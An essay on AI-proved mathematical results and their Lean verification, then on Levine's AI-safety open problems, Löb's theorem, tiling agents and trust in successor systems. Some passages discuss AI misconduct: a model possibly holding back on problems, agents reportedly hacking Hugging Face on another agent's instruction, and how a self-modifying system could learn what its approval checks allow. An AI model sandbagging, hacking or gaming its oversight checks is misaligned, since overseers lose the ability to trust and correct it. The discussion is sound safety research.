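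That same month, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In late October it announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. It also claimed that its model had proved the mathematical existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof while five physicists decide what to do with it.

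### How people checked the Riemann proof

Alpöge released the Lean code for his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November with a four-page note. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, he had worked with Claude for about six weeks, suggesting directions while Claude developed arguments. In the note, which Mint quotes, he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

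The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for accepting the proof:

1. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library without errors and obtained the same exported proof file.
3. Volunteers wrote a file that imports only Mathlib and isolates the statement. Two independent tools, one of them comparator, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
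4. Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof. Two of the others, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

The fourth ground addresses much of the worry that the July kernel bugs raised. The volunteers also ran the checkers on an inert export, which malicious code in the Lean files could not reach. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

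Few people expected the proof so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, had given a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of the year. Mathematicians are still reading a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

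### Levine's invitation

Now that provers are this strong, good problems are the scarcer resource. In September the mathematician Lionel Levine published *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to recruit other mathematicians to AI safety. It organises its material by mathematical field, so that a logician or a geometer can find familiar material quickly. Levine wants AI systems to be *legible* (people can understand how they represent concepts), *steerable* (simple interventions change their behaviour predictably) and *cooperative* (their dealings with people and with each other turn out well for humanity). Agent foundations is only part of this programme. The survey contains eight open problems, MAIS-01 to MAIS-08, and a public repository, also called MAIS, holds many more.

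AI models wrote the first version of the list. One night in July 2026, while Levine slept, Claude Fable produced about 200 pages of open problems. Levine then had GPT-5.6 Sol check that each problem was open, well posed and plausibly relevant to AI safety, and the problems that passed became the repository's first entries. While checking the problem that became MAIS-01, Sol found a gap in a published proof by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, who then corrected his theorem's hypothesis.

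Bob, in Yudkowsky's dialogue about the provability oracle, would have objected that an AI chose which theorems people would think about. Sol's three criteria would not expose a list skewed to draw researchers away from some topic. But the danger is smaller than with an AI's design, because anyone can ignore an open problem and nobody has to build anything from it.

**MAIS-01: how long is a Löbian proof?** Löb's theorem states that if a proof system S proves "if P is provable in S, then P", then S also proves P. Levine asks how many symbols the shortest proof of P might need, given a proof of that conditional with k symbols. The answer would show how much computation two programs need if each cooperates only after finding a short proof that the other will. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalises such programs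 in Lean. Where an outcome depends on an open question about proof length, the paper's theorem states that dependence.

MAIS-01 is nearly formal, but a person must first choose S, a Gödel coding and a way of counting symbols. These choices greatly affect the symbol counts. In the prime-power coding described earlier, the four-symbol sentence S0 = 0 has the code 10,500. A system that writes numbers with repeated successor symbols needs 10,501 symbols to write this code, while one with decimal numerals needs five. Someone must also turn "Determine the least overhead" into a statement to prove by guessing a bound, such as 1,000(k + |P|)³, where |P| is the length of P. A prover can then try to prove or refute it.

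The problem reaches level 3 on the four-level scale if S is the logic the prover works in. If S is Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and the prover works in Lean, the problem is about a proof system other than the prover's own.

**MAIS-02: what an agent's choices reveal about its beliefs.** Suppose a doctor's assistant chooses between treatment A, which can work only if a hidden condition is present, and treatment B, which can work only if it is absent. Experimenters set the probability of the condition to α, tell the assistant, and record its choice. If it always picks the treatment it believes is more likely to work and switches from B to A at α = 0.4, then by its estimates 0.4 × (A's cure rate) = 0.6 × (B's cure rate). The assistant therefore acts as if A cures 1.5 times as often when the condition is present as B does when it is absent.

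Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a theorem based on this trick. If an agent makes near-optimal choices under a large family of such interventions, an experimenter who knows its goal can recover an approximate causal model of the part of the world that matters to that goal. Their method needs unlimited exact information about the agent's choice probabilities. The question in MAIS-02 is how many experiments are enough when each reveals only one sampled action. The setting is easy to define because the variables are binary and the diagram is finite, but again somebody has to propose the bound. The problem belongs at level 2 because it covers every agent that meets the definition.

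**MAIS-08: right for the wrong reason.** In a video game used for training, a coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right, and it kept going right when experimenters moved the coin. Levine reduces the game to one dimension and trains a small network to imitate perfect play, with the coin placed at random in a fraction ε of the training games. He asks how likely a network with random starting weights is to learn to move right even when the coin is to its left. The answer is known for linear policies but not for networks with as few as two hidden neurons, even when ε is zero. This is also a level 2 problem, though its agent is very simple.

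The remaining five are about what networks learn and how they store it. A network with a few thousand numbers per layer seems to represent millions of concepts, or *features*. One hypothesis is that it stores each feature as a direction, and that these directions overlap slightly. Levine illustrates this with five features in a plane, 72 degrees apart. If two neighbouring features are active at full strength, reading off the first one's value gives 1.31 instead of 1. The error is tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

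| Problem | Question | What a prover still needs |
|---|---|---|
| MAIS-03 | When does a standard method for finding feature directions recover the true ones, and when does it merge features that often occur together? | A proposed condition to prove |
| MAIS-04 | How well can a small network perform if its feature directions may overlap only by a set amount? | A proposed formula, though the first case is yes or no: does penalising the average overlap reduce the largest one? |
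| MAIS-05 | Networks that learn to multiply in a finite group use some of the group's basic symmetry patterns. Which ones, and how often? | A proposed probability distribution |
| MAIS-06 | Networks can add on a clock with p hours by giving each neuron a wave of one frequency. Do all the exact solutions that are simplest, in a precise geometric sense, work this way? | Very little, since the question is yes or no and the first case has p = 5 and nine neurons |
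| MAIS-07 | As a network's error falls in steps during training, does a measure of its complexity rise in steps? | A definition, because the usual measure does not apply on the plateaus between steps |

All five belong at level 1 because they contain nothing that chooses or reasons. The other three, MAIS-01 (through its cooperating programs), MAIS-02 and MAIS-08, involve agents. Only MAIS-01 mentions a proof system. None of the eight mentions the prover's own proof system or depends on the prover's present situation.

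The network problems are more relevant to the prover than their scale may suggest. Today's provers are neural networks, and a theorem about MAIS-03 would apply to any network whose activations fit its assumptions. The clock problem, however, concerns networks so small and specific that its solution would reveal almost nothing about the system that found it.

### The theorem people meant

Even when a proof is valid, people need to know whether the formal theorem expresses the claim they intended. If they hope to learn from a written proof, they also need to know whether the formal proof follows the same argument.

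Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, examined the second question. They start with a small true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for that argument in Lean. At x = 0 this factorisation gives −1, while the polynomial equals 1. ChatGPT returned a correct Lean proof that used the right roots. Lean accepted it, but the user's argument was wrong.

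They then compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations with the Lean code released alongside it. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function using four extra derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem uses five, which gives a weaker bound, and its proof sums a different series. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound on a pressure term with a substantially different argument.

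Such differences are unsurprising if the AI's only test is whether Lean accepts the code, because it revises the formal proof until it compiles and has no incentive to keep the original argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to the Hindustan Times.

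For Navier–Stokes, then, the mismatch probably affects how well people understand the result, not whether it is true. But in agent foundations, understanding is much of what researchers want. If a researcher asks why a proposed agent stays safe after modifying itself and reads the prover's English explanation, they could base the next design on an argument that no kernel has checked.

The first question, about the theorem itself, is harder for alignment than for number theory. The volunteers who checked the Riemann proof could compare it with a definition that experts had already vetted, but Levine gives two competing definitions of an agent. In one, an agent maximises a numerical score, and in the other it acts to make its own predictions come true.

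A definition that looks right can still admit an unwanted solution. Suppose people want an agent that others cannot exploit and formalise this as "it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it". A program that always defects meets this definition. Two formalisations of trust can also look like the same idea. "The reasoner accepts a theorem when its successor shows it a valid proof" is easy to satisfy if both use the same proof system. "The reasoner proves that whatever its successor proves is true" is impossible for a consistent reasoner in that case, by Löb's theorem. If a prover established the first, its proof would be valid, and people who wanted the second would see no error message.

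The title of MAIS-02, "Recovering world-models from behavior", raises a similar problem. The theorem behind it assumes that the experimenter knows the agent's goal, and without that assumption the same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and goals. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not change the variables that determine its score, and it leaves open whether the agent stores the recovered model internally. Nobody has proved the broader result that the title suggests, which a team would need to infer a deployed system's beliefs from its behaviour alone.

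Small tests can catch some of these mistakes. Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a project proposal on a funding website, would pair each formal statement with "sanity check" lemmas, which ought to hold if the definitions are right. For the unexploitable agent, one such lemma could require that the agent cooperate with a copy of itself, which rules out the program that always defects. Readers would check the statement and the lemmas, and comparator would check the AI's solution. The proposal also suggests testing how well people spot maliciously written formalisations, which would be valuable because the whole method depends on that ability.

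### Whether the proof is good news

Alpöge's announcement also revived an old argument about dangerous AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann Hypothesis and converts the solar system into computers to do it. Yudkowsky responded to the proof by calling the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of enriched uranium, Understanding AI reports. If theorem proving has as much in common with other kinds of thinking as he told Ngo it does, a system that can prove the hypothesis has probably also become better at many other things.

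Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that models which make such leaps in mathematics will soon make them in AI research, so very powerful AI may be near, but he disagrees that people should therefore expect a worse outcome. He calls it a "lucky ordering for safety" that superhuman research has arrived before broad autonomy in the real world. He adds that Claude worked for weeks with little supervision and did not, as far as anyone knows, break into a university's computers to look for a solution. He argues that a system like that might reverse-engineer the billions of features inside neural networks, and so automate part of alignment research.

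Snider also says that if Claude had called the problem too hard, or steered Alpöge to an easier one, Alpöge would probably not have noticed. He means this as praise for Claude's tenacity, but it weakens his evidence. A success shows that Claude did not hold back on this problem. If it held back on others, those cases would look like ordinary failures, as they would with Alice's box.

Both comments on his post questioned his premises. One asked what "broad real-world autonomy" means and how research differs from it, apart from not involving robots. The other thought the news is good only if alignment is about as hard as the Riemann Hypothesis. If lasting alignment is far harder, or impossible, the same model would be an excellent assistant for building more powerful AI but little help in making it safe. The commenter admitted that this pessimism was an intuition, not an argument.

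Recent events also count against Snider's picture of capable models without wider aims. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents set out to hack the website Hugging Face. Levine notes that their goal came from another AI agent, not a person. Some ended their own runs to get information for others, according to reports that Duclaux and colleagues cite. Those agents came from OpenAI, so they are weak evidence about Claude, but they show that strong research ability does not guarantee the restraint Snider credits to it.

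Snider's proposal also lacks the Riemann proof's clear criterion for success. Alpöge and Claude set out to prove a statement that dates from 1859 and was already in Mathlib, but the features inside a network have no such formal definition. Researchers look for them with sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a network's activations from a few directions at a time. Levine asks whether this recovers features that the network uses or only a convenient way to describe it. Until somebody turns that question into a formal statement, the kernel cannot check a model's feature labels, even if there are a billion of them.

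## Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Problem MAIS-01 on Levine's list is to determine how long proofs that use Löb's theorem have to be. The logician Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955, and its proof takes a dozen lines. The theorem matters for alignment because it blocks the most obvious way for an agent that acts only on proofs to trust a successor as capable as itself.

Let T be a proof system that contains ordinary arithmetic, and let the box refer to provability in T. Logicians also write T ⊢ φ when T proves φ. This is a remark people make about T, whereas □φ can appear inside T's own proofs. Löb's theorem reads:

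If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

The sentence □φ → φ means that if T proves φ, then φ is true. People who rely on T accept this for every φ, but by Löb's theorem, T proves it only when T also proves φ.

### The proof in twelve lines

The proof rests on three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions.

- D1: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. A proof is a finite object, so T can check it step by step and confirm that it exists.
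- D2: T ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). Anyone who has a proof of φ → χ and a proof of φ can join them and add one step to get χ, and T can verify that this always works.
- D3: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is D1 again, except that T itself now carries out the reasoning.

The proof also needs a self-referential sentence. For any φ, Gödel's method gives a sentence ψ such that T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). In words, ψ is equivalent to the claim that if T proves ψ, then φ is true.

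Now suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ). This is the left-to-right half of the equivalence for ψ.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)). T has proved line 1, so by D1 it proves that a proof of line 1 exists.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). D2 distributes the box over the outer arrow.
4. □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ). This is D2 once more, for the inner arrow.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). Lines 3 and 4 chain together.
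6. □ψ → □□ψ. This is D3.
7. □ψ → □φ. Line 6 supplies the □□ψ that line 5 asks for. So if T proves ψ, it also proves φ.
8. □φ → φ. This is the assumption.
9. □ψ → φ. Lines 7 and 8 chain together.
10. ψ. Line 9 is the right-hand side of the equivalence for ψ, so ψ follows.
11. □ψ. T has proved ψ, so D1 applies.
12. φ. This follows from lines 9 and 11.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 8. At line 10, the self-reference lets T prove ψ, because ψ is equivalent to line 9.

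If φ is the false sentence S0 = 0, then □φ → φ is equivalent to ¬□(S0 = 0), the claim that T is consistent. So by Löb's theorem, if T proves its own consistency, it also proves that one equals zero, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The twelve-line proof works for any operator that satisfies the three conditions in a language with sentences like ψ, so the box need not mean "provable". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that this causes serious problems for the standard logics of knowledge and belief. S5 has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If □φ means "the agent knows φ", this axiom is □φ → φ for every φ, and the theorem then implies that the agent knows everything, including that one equals zero. KD45, a common logic of belief, has only the weaker axiom that the agent does not believe a contradiction. This is □φ → φ for a single false φ, which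 is enough to make the logic inconsistent. According to the paper, most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy build on a logic of this kind, so they do not suit agents that can form self-referential sentences. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid these problems.

### Where an agent needs its successor to be right

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to AI in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They considered an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action meets its goal. They asked whether this agent could *tile*, meaning start a line of successors that all follow the same rule.

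Suppose that a program A controls the gates of a dam. Let Safe(n) be the sentence that, in a fixed mathematical model of the river, opening the gates n centimetres keeps the town downstream dry. A opens the gates to n only when it has a proof of Safe(n) in T. It now considers handing the gates to a faster program, B, that follows the same rule and also uses T. Building B is an action too, so A needs a proof that B will keep the town dry. It would go like this:

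1. B opens the gates to n only if it has a T-proof of Safe(n). A can establish this by reading B's code.
2. So if B opens the gates to n, then □Safe(n).
3. If □Safe(n), then Safe(n).
4. So if B opens the gates to n, the town stays dry.

In step 3, A needs the principle "if my successor proves it, it is true". By Löb's theorem, T proves step 3 for a given n only if it proves Safe(n) outright. A could therefore complete the argument only by proving Safe(n) for every n that B might choose, and it would then have little use for B.

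There are values of n for which A cannot prove step 3. Suppose that 500 centimetres floods the town, and that T proves this. Step 3 for n = 500 is then equivalent to the claim that T does not prove Safe(500). An inconsistent system proves everything, so this claim implies that T is consistent, and T cannot prove it. A therefore cannot show that B won't flood the town without carrying out B's whole search in advance. This is the *Löbian obstacle*. It doesn't come from a defect in B, and an engineer who trusts T can see immediately that B is safe.

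A designer usually wants a successor because it will find things that its predecessor could not. Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection*, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they trusted it because they understood how it searched the tree of possible games and concluded in the abstract that it was trying to win and was good at it. Vingean reflection is this kind of reasoning about an agent whose exact decisions the reasoner cannot foresee. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a technical report on the subject by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who treated it as one part of making sure that a self-improving AI remains aligned with human interests. In the dam example, checking every n fails because it is not Vingean.

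A programmer could avoid the obstacle by allowing A to build any successor that follows A's own rule. This works for copies of A, but only because the programmer has decided that they can be trusted. It gives A no grounds for judging a successor with a different design. Agents need to be able to judge such successors if they are to improve.

The obstacle also appears when nobody hands over control. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver described an agent that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The assistant reports that it has proved φ, the sentence the agent needs in order to act. The agent knows that the assistant reasons correctly in the same system, but from this it can conclude only □φ, not φ. It therefore has to check every line of the proof, although it already knows that the check will succeed.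 An agent can get stuck on its own reasoning in the same way when it has a short proof that φ is provable but the proof of φ itself is astronomically long.

Programmers can fix both cases by letting □φ license whatever φ licenses. Weaver gave two others that this does not fix. In one, the agent has proved "φ or □φ". Either half would license the action, but the agent has proved neither. In the other, the agent needs a statement about all numbers, "for every n, P(n)", and has proved only that for every n, T proves P(n). Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether some system could always derive the first statement from the second. Weaver showed that no consistent system containing arithmetic can. Let P(g) be "g is not the code of a T-proof of S0 = 0". T proves that, for every g, T proves P(g). If g is not the code of such a proof, a mechanical check confirms this, and if it is, then T is inconsistent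 and proves everything, including P(g). If T could then derive "for every g, P(g)", it would have proved its own consistency.

### Handing over to a weaker system

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system than its own. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus, for every sentence φ, the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and T₃ extends T₂. An agent that runs on T₃ can complete the four-step argument for a successor on T₂, because step 3 is one of its axioms. That successor can build one on T₁, which can build one on T₀.

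| The agent runs on | Strongest successor in the chain it can trust | What the agent can prove and this successor cannot |
|---|---|---|
| T₃ | T₂ | T₂ is consistent |
| T₂ | T₁ | T₁ is consistent |
| T₁ | T₀ | T₀ is consistent |
| T₀ | none | |

Losing these theorems limits which reports the agent can act on. Suppose that a separate program working in T₂ reports a proof of Safe(40) that is too long to transmit. The original agent on T₃ can open the gates based on the report. Its successor on T₂ cannot, and has to find or check the proof itself. After the next rewrite, the agent on T₁ cannot act on reports from T₁ programs either. After the third rewrite, the agent cannot act on any program's report without finding or checking the proof itself, and it cannot justify building another agent like itself.

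An agent that expects a hundred rewrites can start at T₁₀₀. It could also start with a system that contains every Tₙ and so trusts all of them. But its first rewrite must use a particular Tₙ, and if it picks T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, its descendants have a million rewrites left. Starting higher makes the chain longer, but it still ends. Logicians have proved that no program can list an endless sequence of consistent systems of this kind in which each proves the next one consistent.

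ZFC, the ZF axioms plus the axiom of choice, does not avoid this problem. It has infinitely many axioms and, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes, it can prove that any given finite set of them is consistent. An agent on ZFC can therefore trust a successor that uses only a fixed finite list of axioms. But every proof uses only finitely many axioms, so a successor that may use whichever finite list it needs can use all of ZFC, and the agent cannot trust it. An agent that settles for a fixed list begins a chain like the one above.

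### One system for every successor

*Parametric polymorphism* is a programmers' term for code that works in the same way whatever type of data it receives. In the tiling problem it names a method in which one proof works for every value of an unknown number κ. One version goes as follows. Add the symbol κ to T, and for every formula φ add the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)).

The box now stands for provability in T*, the enlarged system that includes these new axioms. Gödel coding lets an axiom refer to the system that contains it. If T* proves that something holds for κ, and κ is above zero, the axiom lets an agent conclude that it holds for κ − 1.

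We can check that this is safe by induction on κ. When κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition fails, so everything T* proves is true. Suppose that everything T* proves is true when κ is k. When κ is k + 1, each new axiom requires that if T* proves φ(κ), then φ(k) is true, which is what we supposed. So the axioms hold for every value of κ, and T* is consistent.

At the dam, A now has to prove of each action that it keeps the town dry for κ days. On Monday it considers handing over to B, which uses the same T* and acts only on a proof that the town will stay dry for κ days from the day it acts. A checks that Monday's setting is safe. It knows that whatever B does on Tuesday, T* will have proved that the town stays dry for κ days from Tuesday. If κ is above zero, the new axiom gives A κ − 1 dry days from Tuesday. With Monday added, this makes κ days, as A's rule requires. If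 κ is zero, there was nothing to prove. B can repeat the argument on Tuesday for a successor of its own, and no agent in the series has a weaker system than the first. (A must also know that B will find some setting it can accept. Weaver makes a similar assumption in his own construction.)

Löb's theorem still applies to T*, but it causes no problem. For a sentence φ that does not mention κ, the new axiom reduces to κ > 0 → (□φ → φ). To prove □φ → φ without the condition, T* would have to prove κ > 0, which it cannot do because all its axioms remain true when κ is 0.

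However, A never learns how large κ is. A cannot prove that κ is greater than zero, and if κ is zero, A's guarantee is empty. People outside the system who accept the induction know that the theorems of T* hold for every κ, so the town stays dry for any number of days. They can see this only because they believe more than T* proves, and in that sense they supply the trust that A lacks.

Weaver thought the two constructions in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft were clever but had "a nonstandard flavor", and that this was probably unavoidable unless somebody changed the problem. He offered his own construction, which he admitted was also nonstandard. It gives the agents unknown numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each greater than the next. Ordinary whole numbers cannot satisfy the whole list, because they cannot decrease forever. The system is still consistent, because any contradiction would use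 only a finite part of the list, and every finite part can be satisfied. Weaver suggested thinking of κ₁ as "some unspecified very large number". I find no error in this, but it is hard to say what an engineer would learn about a real successor from a guarantee whose strength is given by one of these numbers, when no ordinary whole numbers fit the list.

For cases where nobody hands over control, Weaver proposed a cleaner fix. He added a predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. His axioms let a reasoner infer "φ is assertible" from φ, but not the reverse, and they use a logic that does not assume every sentence about assertibility is true or false. The resulting system proves that everything it proves is assertible. Programmers then add the rule that if φ licenses an action, "φ is assertible" licenses it too. When the assistant reports a proof of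 Safe(40), the agent concludes that Safe(40) is assertible and opens the gates. The same rule handles "φ or □φ" and the statements about all numbers. Weaver also proved that if the original axioms are true, the system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible.

This does not yet let the agent hand over control, because the agent would have to vouch in general for every judgement its successor might make. Weaver's simplest answer was to forbid the successor to act, "reducing it to the role of a theorem proving assistant". The result is something like a mathematical oracle, although Weaver was looking for a successor that an agent could trust.

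### Trust without a proof of soundness

More recent work mostly no longer requires one agent to prove another sound. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study agents that maximise expected utility. They define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. This definition also covers people's trust in an AI, and an AI's willingness to let people make their own decisions about it. They start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning.

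Their main theorem concerns an agent that could rewrite itself today to force a particular choice later. At the dam, it could change its code on Monday so that it opens the gates 40 centimetres on Tuesday whatever it then thinks. The argument has three steps:

1. The rewrite is worth exactly as much as leaving the code alone and opening the gates 40 centimetres on Tuesday anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of a Monday choice and a Tuesday choice.
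3. The agent expects its Tuesday self to choose its part of the best combination, so it loses nothing by leaving the choice until Tuesday.

Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and rely on strong assumptions. They assume, for instance, that a rewrite changes only one later decision and does not force further rewrites. They also assume that the agent's decisions do not suffer from coordination failures. Suppose someone asks an agent twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first press. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes that its other self will probably press red, it does better to press red as well, and it ends up with $5. Such an agent would rewrite itself to press green.

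Step 3 requires the agent to value Tuesday's choice, before it knows what that choice will be, at least as highly as the best option it can name now. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and concede that it almost breaks the Vingean requirement. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, relaxes the assumption. If the agent misjudges the value by some amount, the conclusion weakens by only that amount. Stable trust still requires the error to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, and the calculation does not ensure that it does.

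*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a different replacement for proof, a procedure that revises its estimate of some quantity in response to heuristic arguments. Such a procedure trusts itself if it will change its estimate given only an argument that a persuasive argument exists. Löb's theorem does not seem to rule this out, but nobody yet understands such procedures well enough to test the idea.

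Engineers can avoid the problem by keeping a fixed checker outside the part that changes. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes a tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs) in which a user's program can change the interpreter that runs it. Each change needs a Lean proof that everything that worked before still works the same way. In her example, the system accepts a change that makes "apply 2 to 3 and 4" mean multiplication, giving 24, because the expression had no meaning before. It rejects a change that would double every numeric result. The rules for accepting changes can also change, if the level above in the tower approves.

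The Lean kernel stays fixed, and people trust it for reasons outside the system. If the system proposed to replace Lean's logic with an equally strong one and had to prove in Lean that everything provable in the new logic is true, the Löbian obstacle would return. Amin lists the theory of systems that repeatedly reason about their own soundness as an open question.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies a similar idea without proofs. It keeps the base model frozen and confines changes to a small add-on and the surrounding software. A change goes through only if a statistical test accepts it within a fixed error budget. The method doesn't address whether a system should trust a smarter successor, since the base model never gets smarter.

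### Whether it matters that the prover runs on T

To prove Löb's theorem, a prover has to represent the sentences of T, a box satisfying D1 to D3, and the fixed point ψ, but no agent. The argument about the dam adds one fact about B, that it opens the gates to n only if □Safe(n), so B could be a neural network, a committee or a printed table. On the four-level scale, the tiling problem is about any agent that meets a definition, together with a proof system that may or may not be the prover's own.

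The proof still works if T is the prover's own system. T can carry out the same argument internally to prove □(□φ → φ) → □φ, which is Löb's theorem about T stated in T's own language. The prover does not need to assume that T is the system it is working in.

This is the main reason to think that running on T changes nothing. The twelve lines stay the same if T is replaced by any other system that meets the conditions. A prover working in a different system can follow the proof just as well, as with the two provers that studied a Lean kernel's code.

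Another reason is specific to today's provers. A, in the example, believes only what T proves, but a neural network that writes Lean proofs can judge from other evidence that Lean's logic is probably consistent, as mathematicians do. It can also rely on a lemma that another program has proved without checking every line. Löb's theorem limits what Lean can prove, but not what a user of Lean may reasonably believe. A neural prover that recognised that the theorem applies to Lean's logic would therefore learn something about its tool, which would not show that the prover was unable to trust a successor.

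The opposing argument is about what a prover can do once it has the theorem. Suppose one prover works in T₀ and another in T₁, and both give the same proof of Löb's theorem for T₀. If both are then told that T₀ proves Safe(40), the prover in T₁ can conclude that the setting is safe, but the prover in T₀ cannot. If the prover in T₀ also acts only on proofs and recognises T₀ as its own system, it can infer that it is in A's position. It can also infer that its rule will never let it approve an equal successor by the direct route, that each step down a chain loses something, and that an axiom about κ avoids the loss. A system would need these facts to rewrite itself while keeping its goals, and Bob was afraid of handing them over when Alice proposed asking her oracle for the form of a tiling agent.

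The rules imposed on a neural network can put it in A's position, however it reasons. If a company let a model change its own code only with a Lean proof that the new version's theorems are all true, Löb's theorem would limit which changes the model could get approved. A model that understood this could predict that some harmless successors could never pass, and that a designer who wanted to allow them would have to weaken the test.

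The second argument is right about the use of the theorem, but it depends on two facts that no proof of the theorem contains. The prover's system must be T, and something must tie the prover's actions to proofs in T. A prover that has learned both facts has located itself and can then apply the theorem to its own plans, whether it proved the theorem or read it in a textbook. Any danger here comes from combining the theorem with knowledge of the prover's circumstances, so withholding that knowledge would do more good than withholding the theorem.

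The theorem in *Understanding Trust* comes closer to requiring a self-model. It assumes that the agent is certain its later choices will follow its own decision rule, and the formula for this assumption includes a symbol the agent uses to refer to its own policy. An agent needs a belief about itself to meet the assumption. A prover of the theorem can treat the formula as a hypothesis about some agent's probabilities, and needs no such belief about its own choices.

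## A proof assistant that reasons about its own logic

Löb's theorem implies that a consistent proof system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. People can still describe the system inside itself and prove facts about it that the theorem doesn't rule out, perhaps with an extra assumption. They have done this for proof assistants, starting with the HOL family, named after higher-order logic.

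HOL suits the purpose because it is small. The kernel of HOL Light, one of the HOL family of proof assistants, has about 400 lines of code. Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* uses HOL Light to verify a detailed but imperfect formal description of that kernel, without its rules for making definitions. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, adds those rules and proves the logic sound, meaning that every sentence it derives is true in every model. A model is a choice of mathematical objects for the symbols to refer to.

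But a sentence's truth in a model is a fact about that model, and an agent that receives a proof of "this setting is safe" needs to conclude that the setting is safe. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein of MIRI and Ramana Kumar, presents software that proves □φ → φ for a given φ, using an assumption that HOL cannot prove. Kumar later wrote the case against human models with Garrabrant.

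### Two copies of one logic

Fallenstein and Kumar distinguish *inner HOL*, the logic they describe, from *outer HOL*, the logic in which they reason about it. An inner sentence is a piece of data, a tree of symbols. A model gives it a meaning by assigning a set to each inner type and an element of that set to each inner term. All these sets come from a single outer type, μ.

A function called `to_inner` connects the two copies. For nearly every outer type, such as the whole numbers, it matches the objects of that type one to one with the elements of some set in μ. It does not matter which element stands for which number.

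Take the sentence φ, "for every number t, 0 is not t + 1". Their software handles it like this:

1. It turns φ into data, ⌜φ⌝. The term t + 1, for example, becomes a record that applies a constant named "Suc", for successor, to a variable named "t".
2. Outer HOL can now express □φ as "the rules of inner HOL derive ⌜φ⌝".
3. By the soundness theorem, if □φ holds, then ⌜φ⌝ is true in every model of inner HOL.
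4. The software builds one particular model, in which `to_inner`(0) plays the part of 0 and the successor of `to_inner`(n) is `to_inner`(n + 1). For t = 2, the inner claim "0 is not 2 + 1" is true in this model exactly when `to_inner`(0) differs from `to_inner`(3). Because `to_inner` keeps different numbers apart, that happens exactly when 0 differs from 3.
5. The same reasoning works for every t, and the software proves a *certificate theorem*: ⌜φ⌝ is true in this model exactly when φ holds in outer HOL.
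6. Steps 3 and 5 together give □φ → φ.

None of these steps uses the fact that φ is true. If we replace 0 by 1, the sentence becomes "for every t, 1 is not t + 1", which fails at t = 0. The software proves □φ → φ for this sentence too. Since the sentence is false, the result implies that HOL is consistent, which HOL cannot prove on its own.

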